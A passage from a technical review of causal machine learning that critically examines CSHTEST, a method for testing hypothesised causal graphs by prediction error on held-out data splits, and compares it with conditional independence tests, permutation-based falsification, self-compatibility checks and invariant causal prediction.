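The graph lowered the error by 3% for interventions and 6% for counterfactuals, the queries in the last row. It made no difference to ordinary prediction, even with only 32 observations, where the error was 0.803 with or without the graph. This contrasts with the small-sample gains from masked networks. Pretraining on similar systems may already supply much of what a graph would add.

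The results were mixed on two datasets, about online sales and law school admissions, for which a program had used an established graph to simulate the outcomes of interventions. Using the graph slightly raised the interventional error on the sales data, from 0.455 to 0.463. On the admissions data, it lowered that error from 0.904 to 0.896 but raised the counterfactual error from 0.124 to 0.145. These results are consistent with the theorem, which is about the average over many systems and an ideal model.

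### Causal effects and prediction under shift

These experiments measure predictions about interventions on a treatment, which differ from predictions under distribution shift. In the cancer example, weight loss has no effect on cancer, so an ideal causal model predicts no change in cancer risk for someone who loses weight on a prescribed diet. But when a patient arrives having already lost weight, the weight loss may be evidence of cancer, and it is still worth using after a mild shift. Knowing the exact effect is therefore not enough to decide whether a predictor should include weight loss next year.

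The two tasks coincide when the shift is someone setting T regardless of its usual causes and T is the only input, because the interventional answer is then also the right prediction. For other shifts, a lower error on causal effects is at most indirect evidence of robustness. Low error on the "out-of-distribution" systems of Zhu and colleagues is also at most indirect evidence. Their functions are unfamiliar to the model, but the model receives observations from each system it must predict. These systems therefore don't test what happens when a correlation changes between training and use, as it does under the screening policy.

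### Partial and wrong graphs

The gains in *Use What You Know* were also small in absolute terms on simulated data. In most of its simulated systems, intervening on the treatment gave nearly the same outcomes as observing it. A statistical test detected a difference in 12.6% of 10,000 systems, but it would have detected one in about 5% by chance even if no differences existed. The graph helped most in the 20% of systems with the largest differences, as expected from the theory.

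Partial knowledge was more useful on a benchmark that combines real patient or worker records with simulated outcomes. The supplied matrix encoded only the assumption that no hidden confounder affected both treatment and outcome, and left the relations among the other variables open. The error in individual treatment effects fell from 6.28 to 5.49 on a dataset about premature infants, and the relative error in the average effect fell from 0.46 to 0.17 on another dataset. On a third, with 141 treated and 2,266 untreated people, the error in the average effect rose from 0.98 to 1.09, though the graph helped after the researchers balanced the groups.

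A competing model, CausalPFN, did much better on the infant data without a graph, with an individual-effect error of 0.58. Its developers had trained it specifically on systems that satisfy the benchmark's assumption. Training on suitable data can therefore matter more than giving a general model the same assumption.

To measure the effect of wrong information, the researchers started with the complete, correct ancestral matrix for systems from their simulator. They then either replaced a fraction of the entries with 0, for "unknown", or flipped the signs of the same fraction, turning causes into non-causes and vice versa. Hiding entries increased the error gradually, whereas flipping them increased it quickly and substantially. When they hid every entry in a related test, the model's squared error no longer differed significantly from that of a model trained without graphs.

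Flipping signs in the matrix may overstate the harm of a typical expert's mistake. If smoking causes cancer, flipping only the entry for whether cancer causes smoking produces a matrix in which each causes the other. Only a graph with cycles has such a matrix, and the model never received one in training.

The researchers conclude that leaving an uncertain relation blank is far better than guessing. The two-variable example supports this when the guess is random. With T set to 2, a blank entry gives a prediction of 0.25 and an excess squared error of 0.0625. The wrong direction gives a prediction of 0 and an excess of 0.25, so choosing a direction by coin toss gives an average excess of 0.125. But an expert who is right more than 75% of the time would do better to state a direction, because the expected excess then falls below 0.0625.

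## Testing a hypothesised graph by its error on held-out regions

An expert who is unsure about an arrow in a causal graph can use CSHTEST, the method of Jiang and colleagues, to test the arrow against data. The user builds a masked network for each candidate graph, trains it on part of one variable's range, tests it on the rest, and prefers the graph with the lowest error.

The team presented it in 2022 at a workshop on synthetic data. An earlier version, *Hypothesis Testing using Causal and Causal Variational Generative Models* (2022), describes nearly the same models under different names and contains some results missing from the later version.

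### Where the method comes from

The method grew out of generative models, networks that produce new data resembling their training data. In *CausalGAN*, Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017) generated faces together with labels describing them. One network produced the labels from a given causal graph, and another drew a face to match. This approach needs the complete graph among the labels, according to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023). *CausalVAE* (2020) added a causal layer to a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder turns each record into a few roughly normally distributed numbers z, and its decoder turns them back into the record. The causal layer relates these numbers by z = Aᵀz + ε, where A is a learned matrix of arrow strengths and ε is noise. In *De-Biasing Generative Models using Counterfactual Methods*,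 Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2022) objected that ε could supply everything the decoder needs, in which case A could be all zeros. They removed ε and fixed in advance which variables have no causes, so that a user could delete an arrow after training. In their pictures of a pendulum in sunlight, deleting the arrow from the sun to the shadow's position kept the shadow still when the sun moved, whereas in CausalVAE the shadow still moved. CSHTEST keeps the modified layer but learns no arrows, because the user supplies the whole graph.

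### The structural matrix

The pendulum is also the main example for CSHTEST. It has four variables: the pendulum's angle, the sun's position, and the width and position of the shadow. The angle and the sun have no causes, and each affects both shadow variables. The user encodes this in a structural matrix

S = A + D

where A is the adjacency matrix of the graph and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each variable that has no causes. For the true pendulum graph, S is:

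| | angle | sun | width | position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **angle** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **sun** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **width** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **position** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column is the mask for one variable. (In the matrix for the cancer chain, the masks were the rows.) Bhat (2024), in *Robust Modeling through Causal Priors and Data Purification in Machine Learning*, works through a record with the values 0.57, 0.66, 0.43 and 1.78. To predict the shadow's position, the model multiplies the record by the last column, which leaves 0.57, 0.66, 0 and 0. A small network then turns these into an estimate of 1.78. In general,

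x̂ᵢ = ηᵢ(Sᵢ ∘ x)

where x is the record, Sᵢ is column i of the matrix, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and ηᵢ is the network for variable i. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between x and x̂ over all the variables. Every network receives the recorded values of its parents, so a bad prediction of one variable does not affect the predictions of its descendants.

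A variable without causes has no parents. The 1 on the diagonal gives its network the variable itself as input, so the network only has to learn to copy it. The total error therefore combines the error from copying these variables with the error from predicting the others from their parents. Even copying can be inaccurate for values outside the training range.

Comparisons between graphs are also fair only if their diagonals match. If the hypothesis is that there are no arrows, every variable is without causes, so the diagonal is all ones and every network just copies its input. On noisy data this empty graph should have a lower error than the true one, because copying reproduces the noise in the shadow measurements, which no function of the angle and the sun can predict.

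The earlier version of the method also allows a variable to be an input to its own network, alongside its parents, to account for possible confounders. Such a network could copy the variable's value from input to output without using the parents. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues use dropout, which blocks each input at random with a fixed probability during training.

### The variational form

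CSVHTEST adds encoders and decoders so that the model can generate new records. Each variable xᵢ has its own small encoder, which turns it into a number zᵢ. The masked networks predict each zᵢ from the z values of its parents, and small decoders turn the predictions back into measurements. Unlike the encoders in many VAEs, these do not compress the data. Because each one handles a single variable, the mask still controls which variables each output can depend on.

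The loss has three parts:

reconstruction error + λ₁ × KL(z ‖ standard normal) + λ₂ × (error in predicting z)

The KL term keeps the encoded values close to a normal distribution, which the user can later sample from. The last term makes the masked networks do the predicting, so the encoder and decoder only change the scale and shape of the variables. Jiang and colleagues intended this model mainly for noisy data, where they report that it often works better than CSHTEST.

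### Quantile splits and the decision rule

The user creates a shifted test set by splitting the data at the 25% or 75% quantile and training on the larger part. If the pendulum's angles are spread evenly between −45 and 45 degrees, a cut at the 75% quantile gives training angles from −45 to 22.5 degrees and test angles from 22.5 to 45.

Splitting on the angle, like intervening on it, does not change the mechanisms of the shadow variables. Splitting on an effect, such as the shadow position, can bias the training data when the data is noisy. If the test set contains the largest shadow positions, the training set lacks the cases in which noise pushed the shadow past the cutoff. Near the cutoff, the average shadow position in the training data is therefore too small for a given angle and sun position, and even a network with the true graph learns a biased relation.

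Under the decision rule, the user prefers whichever of two graphs has the lower error on the majority of the shifted splits. Bhat recommends using as many variables and quantiles as the data and computing budget allow. The rule does not specify how much lower the error must be or what to do when each graph has the lower error on half of the splits, and it does not control the rate of false alarms.

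### The true graph against no graph

Jiang and colleagues first compared their models, given the true pendulum graph, with networks of similar size that had no graph. The shifted split held out the top quarter of the pendulum's angles. These are the test errors:

| Model | Random split | Shifted split |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.02 | 10.27 |
| CSHTEST | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| VAE | 0.06 | 89.4 |
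| CSVHTEST | 0.51 | 38.62 |

On shifted data, the plain network's error is about 40 times that of CSHTEST. CSVHTEST's error is less than half the VAE's, but nearly four times that of the plain network, which has no causal information.

Bhat concludes from the random split that the causal models perform the same as the others and that the causal layer loses nothing. This is reasonable for CSHTEST, whose error is 0.03 against 0.02, but CSVHTEST's error is more than eight times that of the VAE.

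An appendix to the earlier version gives the VAE's test error on the random split as 159.64 instead of 0.06, while CSVHTEST's error is still 0.51. If the appendix is right, CSVHTEST did far better than the VAE on unshifted data. But the VAE's error would then be higher on unshifted data than on shifted data, which suggests that it had not trained properly and was a poor baseline for either split.

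Some of the variances in the appendix are implausible. CSHTEST's average error of 0.26 is listed with a variance of 22.6. Because errors cannot be negative, these two figures would require more than 300 training runs, nearly all with errors close to zero and one with a very large error. The later pendulum experiments used 40 runs. Either the average or the variance is probably wrong, so the 40-fold advantage is unreliable.

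The advantage may not come entirely from avoiding spurious correlations, either. An unmasked network that reconstructs all four variables receives each one as an input, so it could in principle achieve zero error by copying. Its error of 10.27 would then partly measure how badly it copies angles absent from its training data. The mask makes copying easier by giving the angle's network only the angle, which is a different benefit from the one the robustness argument describes.

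### Leaky and lossy hypotheses

The comparison above tests whether a true graph helps. To test whether the method can identify a wrong graph, Jiang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A leaky hypothesis adds arrows to the true graph, and a lossy hypothesis omits some of the true graph's arrows.

The structural Hamming distance between two graphs is the number of entries in which their adjacency matrices differ. Starting from smoking → cancer → weight loss, adding an arrow from smoking to weight loss gives a leaky graph at distance 1. Deleting the arrow from cancer to weight loss gives a lossy graph, also at distance 1. Reversing that arrow instead counts as one deletion and one addition, so the distance is 2 and the net distance, additions minus deletions, is 0.

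Jiang and colleagues expect that a network with a leaky graph can learn to ignore the extra input, though it may overfit, while a network with a lossy graph lacks information it needs. Bhat's thesis makes the stronger claim that a lossy graph should never do better than the true one, except through noise or limited samples. The empty graph is a counterexample if each variable that loses all its parents gets a 1 on the diagonal.

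### Simulated graphs

The simulations used graphs with four variables and four arrows, or five variables and five arrows. All mechanisms were linear, with random weights. For each size, Jiang and colleagues drew ten true graphs, then made five altered graphs at each distance from 1 to 4. They generated 100 training points per graph, either without noise or with a signal about three times as strong as the noise. They trained CSHTEST on the lower 75% of each variable in turn and tested it on the rest.

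For each pair of distances, they calculated the probability that the graph closer to the truth had the lower error on the shifted data. A value of 50% would mean that the test does no better than a coin toss.

The probabilities jumped wherever a graph lacked arrows, rather than changing smoothly with distance from the true graph. A graph with two missing arrows did markedly worse than any graph closer to the true one. Among graphs at the same distance, those with more added and fewer missing arrows tended to do better. The test is therefore mostly sensitive to missing arrows, which agrees with the argument about lossy graphs.

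Linear mechanisms are also a favourable case, because the networks used a smooth activation function similar to the ReLU, and such networks extrapolate straight lines better than curves. The sample is also small, because all the altered graphs and splits derive from the same ten true graphs per size.

Bhat suggests that researchers could run similar simulations for their own problem and use the resulting probabilities to interpret a test on real data. But those probabilities depend on each graph's distance from the truth, and a researcher with two candidates knows only how far they are from each other. The simulations also estimate how often the closer graph wins, whereas the researcher needs the probability that the winning graph is closer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the closer graph wins 70% of the time, and that an expert gave one graph a 20% chance of being the closer one.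 If that graph wins, Bayes' rule raises its chance to 37%, so the other graph is still more likely to be closer.

### Six hypotheses about the pendulum

For the pendulum, Jiang and colleagues compared the true graph with five altered ones. They added noise to the shadow variables, with a signal ten times as strong as the noise, and trained each model 40 times. One split held out the highest sun positions and the other the highest shadow positions. Bhat gives the average test errors with their standard deviations:

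| Graph | Change from the true graph | Sun split | Shadow split |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | none | 7.14 ± 0.92 | 10.63 ± 1.09 |
| Leaky | one arrow added | 7.41 ± 0.98 | 11.02 ± 0.93 |
| Doubly leaky | two added | 7.21 ± 0.79 | 10.98 ± 2.16 |
| Mixed | one added, one removed | 11.66 ± 1.15 | 14.75 ± 1.08 |
| Lossy | one removed | 13.48 ± 1.06 | 17.29 ± 1.16 |
| Doubly lossy | two removed | 13.26 ± 0.92 | 17.56 ± 0.60 |

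Every graph that is missing an arrow from the true graph has a clearly higher error than the true graph. This includes the mixed graph, which has the same number of arrows as the true graph, so the test is sensitive to more than the number of arrows.

The leaky graphs perform about as well as the true one. The true graph has the lowest average error on both splits, so the majority rule would choose it, but the differences are too small to rely on. The differences between the true graph and the graph with one extra arrow are 0.27 and 0.39, with a standard error of about 0.2 at 40 runs each. Bhat leaves separating such graphs to future research and suggests preferring the one with the fewest arrows, which would be the researcher's choice rather than a result of the held-out errors.

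The error also does not rise consistently with a graph's distance from the true graph. Removing two arrows raised the error about as much as removing one, and the mixed graph, at distance 2, had a lower error than the lossy graph, at distance 1. So although out-of-distribution error detects missing arrows well, it is a poor measure here of how close a graph is to the true one.

The earlier version of the paper had a simpler test with three graphs. The test errors were 0.01 for the true graph, 0.02 for a leaky one and 19.28 for a lossy one. But the lossy graph could already be recognised from its training error, which was 0.52 compared with 0.01 for the true graph. A missing cause usually makes predictions worse on unshifted data as well. The shift made the difference much larger, but it was not needed to find the problem. (In the same version's comparison with a plain network, the true graph's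 error on shifted data was 0.26, not 0.01, and the text does not reconcile the two.)

Jiang and colleagues dropped two other hypotheses from the analysis because they performed badly. One reversed every arrow. The other added an arrow from the angle to the sun and changed the sun's diagonal entry from 1 to 0. The sun's network then had to predict the sun's position from the angle, which is impossible because the two are independent. The doubly leaky graph has the same extra arrow but keeps the 1 on the diagonal, and it tied with the true graph. Whether the test rejects this arrow therefore depends on the diagonal entry, which an expert might consider a technical setting.

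### Sensitivity to training choices

The evidence for a graph is an average error over several training runs, so anything that affects training can affect the conclusion. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to the networks' size and settings. They also found that the many zeros in the masked inputs made training unstable, and they compared several optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights.

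The main comparison was between two optimisers, AdaBelief and PSGD, in 176 test cases with three runs each. PSGD had the lower error in 171 cases and the lower variance in 148, but each optimiser did badly or failed to converge under some conditions. A table lists results for graphs with four variables and nonlinear mechanisms. "Wrong" means a graph at distance 1 from the truth, and in the noisy cases the signal was about five times as strong as the noise.

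| Model and data | Graph | AdaBelief | PSGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSHTEST, noisy | true | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| CSHTEST, noisy | wrong | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| CSVHTEST, noisy | true | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| CSVHTEST, noisy | wrong | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| CSVHTEST, no noise | true | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CSVHTEST, no noise | wrong | 0.18 | 0.00 |

CSVHTEST is meant for noisy data, but on such data it had a lower error with the wrong graph than with the true one, whichever optimiser it used. The error of 0.90 has a variance of 1.54 over three runs, so one of the runs may have failed. On data without noise, the error distinguished the two graphs with AdaBelief but not with PSGD, so a researcher could reach a different conclusion about the same graph by switching optimisers.

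The table also lists exactly the same error and variance for the random split and all four shifted splits, for every combination of model, noise and graph. Five separate experiments would not agree to three significant figures. Most likely one result was copied into all five rows, in which case the table contains no evidence about distribution shift. The repetition may also affect the total count. AdaBelief had the lower error in only five of the 176 cases, and these may be one result counted five times, since the noisy CSVHTEST model with the true graph accounts for five rows of the table.

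An earlier design in Bhat's thesis was even less stable. It linked small networks according to a simulated graph of a student's oral exam. Its average test error on the linear version of the problem was 0.34, slightly better than a plain network's 0.37, but only after Bhat excluded runs whose validation error was above a fixed limit. With all runs included, the average was 97.81.

### Trauma patients

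The only test on real data used records of patients with head injuries from ground-level falls. Jiang and colleagues chose five variables: age, diastolic blood pressure, the Glasgow Coma Scale score (a measure of consciousness; lower is worse), whether the patient had other illnesses, and whether doctors operated. They selected three of these with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions.

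Nobody knows the true graph, so the paper compares two plausible ones, H1 and H2. H2 has an arrow from age to other illnesses that H1 lacks. The main text reports a test error of 0.035 for H1 and 0.025 for H2, and concludes that H2 is probably the better causal model.

The detailed tables include two shifted splits, one that held out the highest quarter of blood pressures and one that held out the lowest quarter of coma scores.

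| Model | Blood pressure, H1 | Blood pressure, H2 | Coma score, H1 | Coma score, H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSHTEST | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| CSVHTEST | 0.23 | 0.17 | 1.08 | 3.83 |
| Plain network | 7.16 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 1.63 |
| VAE | 11.19 | 8.78 | 2.01 | 3.44 |

The figures in the main text match the blood pressure split after rounding. The order is reversed on the coma score split, where H2 has twice the error of H1. Each graph has the lower error on one split, so the majority rule gives a tie. Averaging the two splits would favour H1, at 0.035 against 0.045. CSVHTEST also favours H2 on blood pressure and H1 on coma score. The published results therefore do not support preferring H2 under the method's own rule.

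The bottom two rows raise a more serious doubt. The plain network and the VAE contain no causal graph, so their errors should be the same in the H1 and H2 experiments apart from random variation. But both follow the same pattern as the causal models, with lower errors in the H2 experiments on the blood pressure split and higher errors on the coma score split. The plain network's error falls from 7.16 to 1.02 on the blood pressure split and, like CSHTEST's, roughly doubles on the coma score split.

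The two baseline networks don't contain the arrow from age to other illnesses, so the arrow cannot explain the difference between them. Something else must have differed between the two sets of experiments, such as the random starting weights, the training settings or the variables the baselines had to predict. This could also explain the differences between the causal models. A better experiment would train both causal models on identical data with the same settings, repeat this for many random samples of the patients, and check that the baselines' results are equal.

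Expert knowledge arguably favours H2 anyway, since older people tend to have more illnesses. But the reconstruction error covers all five variables, so it does not isolate how well age predicts illness. If the "other illnesses" variable has no parents in H1, the new arrow may also have changed its diagonal entry, so that the model has to predict the variable instead of copying it.

These tables support a weaker conclusion, that a masked network can do well on held-out regions without the true graph. CSHTEST has a much lower error than the plain network on both splits, whichever graph it uses (0.03 against 0.84 in the closest comparison), and at least one of the two graphs must be wrong.

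### Later work

Bhat's thesis repeats the pendulum and trauma results, including the preference for H2, and describes fit on shifted test data as an effective way to compare causal hypotheses. It proposes extending the method by using entropy to choose between leaky graphs and by combining it with algorithms that learn part of the graph. Another thesis from the same university, *On robust estimation in causal machine learning*, lists structural hypothesis testing with VAEs among its contributions.

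No other group appears to have published a replication of CSHTEST, though research on the generative models it came from has continued. *FlexCausal* (2026), for example, represents each causal factor in an image with a block of several numbers instead of one, and relates the blocks through nonlinear functions with added noise. Like CausalVAE, it is designed to separate the causal factors in images, which is a different task from deciding between two experts' graphs.

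## What a graph test can establish, and what it cannot

CSHTEST detected missing arrows well but hardly detected extra ones. Better training and more data would make its results less random, but several of its limits come from how it splits the data and would remain even with perfect networks and unlimited data. Other tests of causal graphs avoid some of these limits, usually by making stronger assumptions or using data from real changes in the system.

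### What a quantile split changes

Suppose an engineer predicts a target Y from several features and holds out all rows in which one of the features, X₂, is above a cutoff. The features of a row already determine which side of the cutoff it is on, so knowing the side adds no information about Y:

P(Y | all features, held out) = P(Y | all features, not held out) = P(Y | all features)

The split changes which feature values occur, but the best all-feature predictor is the same function on both sides.

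In the linear example from the section on theory, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the all-feature predictor's error rises from 0.5 to 1.5 if the effect of Y on X₂ disappears. If we instead hold out the top quarter of X₂, its error stays at 0.5. The causal predictor's error rises from 1 to about 1.29, because a high X₂ often means that noise has pushed Y above its usual value for that X₁. An ideal predictor that uses X₂ therefore has a larger advantage over the causal predictor on this split than on ordinary data.

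When a masked network still beats an unmasked one on a quantile split, the reason must be how the networks learn. The masked network may extrapolate better beyond the training range, or it may need fewer cases because it has fewer inputs. Both are useful, but neither is protection against a broken correlation, because the split does not break one. Testing for that protection requires data in which a mechanism has changed, such as records collected after a new screening policy took effect.

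### Splitting on an effect

The equation above applies to predictions from all the features. When the data are split on an effect of the target, such as the pendulum's shadow position, the relation between the target and its parents alone can change, sometimes by a lot.

Let X be a standard normal variable and Y = X + U, where U is independent noise with variance 1. Keep the lowest 75% of Y for training, which means all rows with Y below about 0.95. The true average of Y for a given X is X itself, but the two parts of the data have different averages:

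| X | True average of Y | Average in the training rows | Average in the held-out rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.06 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.44 | 2.27 |

At X = 1, about half of the cases have a Y above the cutoff, and the training data is missing all of them. A network with the correct graph and unlimited training data would learn to output 0.17 there, but Y would average 1.77 in its test cases. This large error would not be evidence against the graph.

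*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) requires that the variable used to split the data be neither the target nor anything the target affects, directly or indirectly, so that the target has the same distribution given its parents in every part of the data. Jiang and colleagues split their simulated data on every variable in turn and score the prediction of every variable, so some of their splits break this condition in any graph with at least one arrow.

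The distortion does not occur in data without noise, which includes some of the simulations by Jiang and colleagues. If Y were exactly equal to X, removing rows with a high Y would remove rows with a high X, and the remaining rows would still show the correct relation. In the noisy simulations, the distortion affects all the candidate graphs, though not necessarily equally. A missing cause can still stand out, as it did when they held out the highest shadow positions, but a small difference between two graphs on such a split is hard to interpret.

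### Graphs that produce the same data

Here are two models with opposite arrows. The noise terms U and W are normal and independent of the cause.

- X → Y: X has variance 1, and Y = X + U, where U has variance 1.
- Y → X: Y has variance 2, and X = Y/2 + W, where W has variance ½.

In both models X has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so with normal variables the joint distribution is identical. The quantile splits, the networks trained on them and the networks' errors therefore also have the same distribution under both models. So a test reaches any given conclusion equally often whichever way the true arrow points. The same applies to any Markov equivalent graphs whose mechanisms can produce the same distribution.

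The two graphs need not have equal errors. A CSHTEST-type network copies the variable without parents and predicts the other one. On unshifted data, with perfect copying, the total error is 1 for X → Y and 0.5 for Y → X. Y → X has the lower error even if X is the cause, only because X varies less than Y. If we rescale both variables to variance 1, both graphs have an error of 0.5.

Quantile splits break the tie arbitrarily. Holding out high values of X preserves the relation that a model based on X → Y has to learn and distorts the one that a model based on Y → X has to learn. Holding out high values of Y does the reverse. With rescaled variables, each split therefore favours the graph in which the variable the analyst chose to split on is the cause.

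We can identify the direction if we make extra assumptions. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) lists three that earlier researchers had used: noise that is not normally distributed, noise with the same variance for every variable, and nonlinear functions with additive noise. In the example above, assuming equal variances would rule out the second model, because the noise variances are both 1 in the first model but 2 and ½ in the second.

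Even when such an assumption holds, average error may be the wrong quantity to compare. Let X and U be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, with Y = X + U. The average of X for a given Y is still Y/2, so after rescaling, the two directions again have the same average error on unshifted data. But the spread of X depends on Y. When Y is 0, X can be anything from −1 to 1, and when Y is 2, X must be 1. The reversed model requires noise that does not depend on Y, so a test of whether the residuals are independent of the input would reject it.

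### Why extra arrows survive

With unlimited data, comparing prediction errors cannot reject a hypothesised graph that contains all the true arrows and a few extra ones. An extra parent of a variable cannot be one of its descendants, because that would create a cycle. Given its true parents, a variable is independent of all its other non-descendants, so the extra parent adds no information about it, and the hypothesised graph gives the same predictions as the true one.

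With limited data, the unnecessary input increases error slightly, by about 1/N in a linear regression with N training cases, as in the three-variable chain from the section on added data. A larger dataset doesn't make this increase easier to detect, because random variation in the difference between the two models' test errors also shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If three quarters of the cases are used for training and one quarter for testing, the true graph has the lower test error about 59% of the time, whether there are a thousand cases or a million. Testing instead on the quarter of cases with the highest values of the unnecessary input raises this to about 67%.

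A missing arrow is easier to detect than an unnecessary one, because leaving out a real cause adds a fixed amount to the error, while the random variation shrinks as the sample grows. Data can therefore contradict a graph only where it leaves out an arrow. A graph that links every pair of variables leaves out none, so it can fit any distribution. To argue against an arrow, a researcher can use the data to estimate an upper limit on the strength of the effect and show that this limit is negligible.

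### Testing the independences directly

Without training a predictor for each variable, researchers can also test the conditional independences that a graph implies. The chain smoking → cancer → weight loss implies that smoking and weight loss are independent among people with the same cancer status. An analyst can split the patients by cancer status and check whether smokers in each group have lost weight more often than non-smokers. Shuffling the smoking column within each group shows how large a difference to expect by chance, so the analyst can set the false-alarm rate at 5%.

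This works because many patients have the same cancer status. If the graph requires conditioning on a continuous variable such as blood pressure, hardly any two patients match exactly. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful test can then work for all distributions. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which the independence holds, its chance of detecting any given dependence is also at most 5%, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't help, and neither does limiting the variables to a bounded range.

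Their proof hides one variable in the digits of another. Suppose X and Y are dependent given Z. Round Z to six decimal places and write the digits of a rounded X after them. The new Z differs from the old one by about a millionth at most, but anyone who has it can read off X, so X no longer adds anything about Y. The independence now holds, although the dataset looks almost exactly as it did before. A test that accepts the new data must accept the old data too. (The full proof adds a little noise, so that all the variables remain continuous.)

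The theorem also covers comparisons of two conditional distributions, such as P(disease | blood pressure) in two hospitals. So without further assumptions, no test can confirm or refute that a mechanism with continuous inputs is the same in both places.

The practical conclusion is that a test must assume something about how the variables depend on Z. Shah and Peters proposed one whose assumptions are fairly easy to judge. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z by any regression method, multiplies the two residuals for each of the n cases, and computes

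T = √n × (average product) / (standard deviation of the products)

If X and Y are independent given Z, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the test rejects independence at the 5% level when the absolute value of T exceeds 1.96. Apart from some mild technical conditions, this requires the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, so neither regression has to be very accurate. But the test can miss a dependence if the products of the residuals average out to zero. For example, if X is a standard normal variable unrelated to Z, and Y is X² plus noise, the average product is zero although Y depends on X.

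### Comparing a graph with shuffled versions of itself

A graph with ten or twenty variables implies many conditional independences, and real data usually violates some of them even if the graph is good. A hidden confounder or a test with a higher false-alarm rate than intended can cause a violation. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for a baseline to compare the number of violations with.

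1. List the independences that the graph implies between each variable and its non-descendants, given its parents, and count how many of them the data violates.
2. Shuffle the variables' names among the positions in the graph, keeping the pattern of arrows, and count again. Repeat this many times.
3. Calculate the share of shuffled graphs that have as few violations as the original, or fewer.

The graph passes if this share is at most 5%. Otherwise Eulig and colleagues call it falsified, provided that it was falsifiable. They check falsifiability by calculating the share of shuffled graphs that are Markov equivalent to the original. If this second share is above 5%, the graph's independences are not distinctive enough for the test.

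Small graphs fail this check. The chain from smoking through cancer to weight loss has six possible orders, and cancer is in the middle in two of them, so the share is 33%. For the true pendulum graph, where two causes each affect two shadow variables, the share is 4 out of 24, or 17%. The shuffling test therefore cannot reject either graph at the 5% level, however much data is available. For a graph that links every pair of variables, the share is 100%, so the procedure at least identifies a graph that has no testable implications.

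Eulig and colleagues applied the test to three real systems with generally accepted graphs. The data violated 8% of the implied independences for a network of 11 signalling proteins, 50% for a graph of six car characteristics, and 22% for a system of 39 cloud services. All three graphs passed, with a share of 3.1% for the proteins. All three would have been rejected under a rule that allowed at most 5% violations.

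They also made deliberately wrong versions of these graphs by deleting, reversing and adding arrows. On all three datasets, the test rejected graphs on average once the number of changes reached half the number of true arrows. For the protein network, which has 19 arrows, that is about ten changes. On simulated data, the test rejected graphs across all the settings only once there were one and a half times as many changes as arrows. The test is therefore much better suited to detecting a badly wrong graph than to deciding between two experts who disagree about one arrow.

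The test can still be demanding. On the protein data, graphs from two discovery algorithms, NOTEARS and CAM, did not do significantly better than shuffled ones, while those from a third, LiNGAM, did. But an algorithm that fits its graph to the independences in the data has an unfair advantage, because the test checks those same independences.

The 5% threshold limits the chance that a randomly labelled graph passes, but not the chance that a correct graph fails, which depends on the amount of data and on the independence tests. With ten observations, the true graphs of some simulated ten-variable systems failed on average. Passing means that the graph matches the data better than chance, but Markov equivalent graphs can pass equally well.

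### Checking a discovery algorithm for contradictions

When a graph comes from an algorithm instead of an expert, another check is to run the algorithm again on fewer variables. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a standard algorithm outputs that X causes Y when it analyses them with one third variable, and that Y causes X when it analyses them with a different one. At least one of these results is wrong, and more data would not remove the contradiction here, because the data violates one of the algorithm's assumptions.

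They turned this into a score, the share of checkable pairs of variables for which the results contradict each other about a causal effect. Contradictions were common even in 100 simulated datasets that satisfied the assumptions of the algorithm they tested. Graphs with more contradictions tended to be further from the truth, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the true graph's density. When they used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, the chosen setting did better in 68% of the datasets, equally well in 4% and worse in 28%.

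This is useful for tuning an algorithm, but Faller and colleagues point out that it can't settle a dispute about a particular graph. An algorithm may find the correct graph from all the variables and still contradict itself on a subset. An algorithm can also be worthless yet never contradict itself, for example if it ranks the variables by a simple property, draws every possible arrow along that ranking, and assumes hidden confounding everywhere. They also give no threshold of inconsistency above which to reject the results.

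### Using real changes of environment

Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, needs data from at least two environments in which some mechanisms differ. It tests sets of features for a stable relation to the target and identifies as causes only the features that appear in every set that passes.

The linear example with one cause and one effect shows how this works. Let b, the strength of the effect of Y on X₂, be 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. With unlimited data, these are the best predictors of Y and their errors:

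| Features | b = 1 | b = 0 | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, error 2 | 0, error 2 | yes |
| X₁ | X₁, error 1 | X₁, error 1 | yes |
| X₂ | ⅔X₂, error 0.67 | 0, error 2 | no |
| X₁ and X₂ | ½X₁ + ½X₂, error 0.5 | X₁, error 1 | no |

The change in b rules out any graph in which X₂ is a parent of Y, although X₂ improves predictions in the first environment. But the method does not yet identify X₁ as a cause, because the empty set also passes the test. If the variance of X₁ also doubles in the second environment, the variance of Y rises from 2 to 3. The empty set then fails, and only X₁ remains.

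A quantile split on X₂ would have led to the opposite conclusion. It preserves the relation of Y to X₁ and X₂ together but changes the relation of Y to X₁ alone, so the test would wrongly accept both features as parents of Y and reject the correct set, which contains only X₁.

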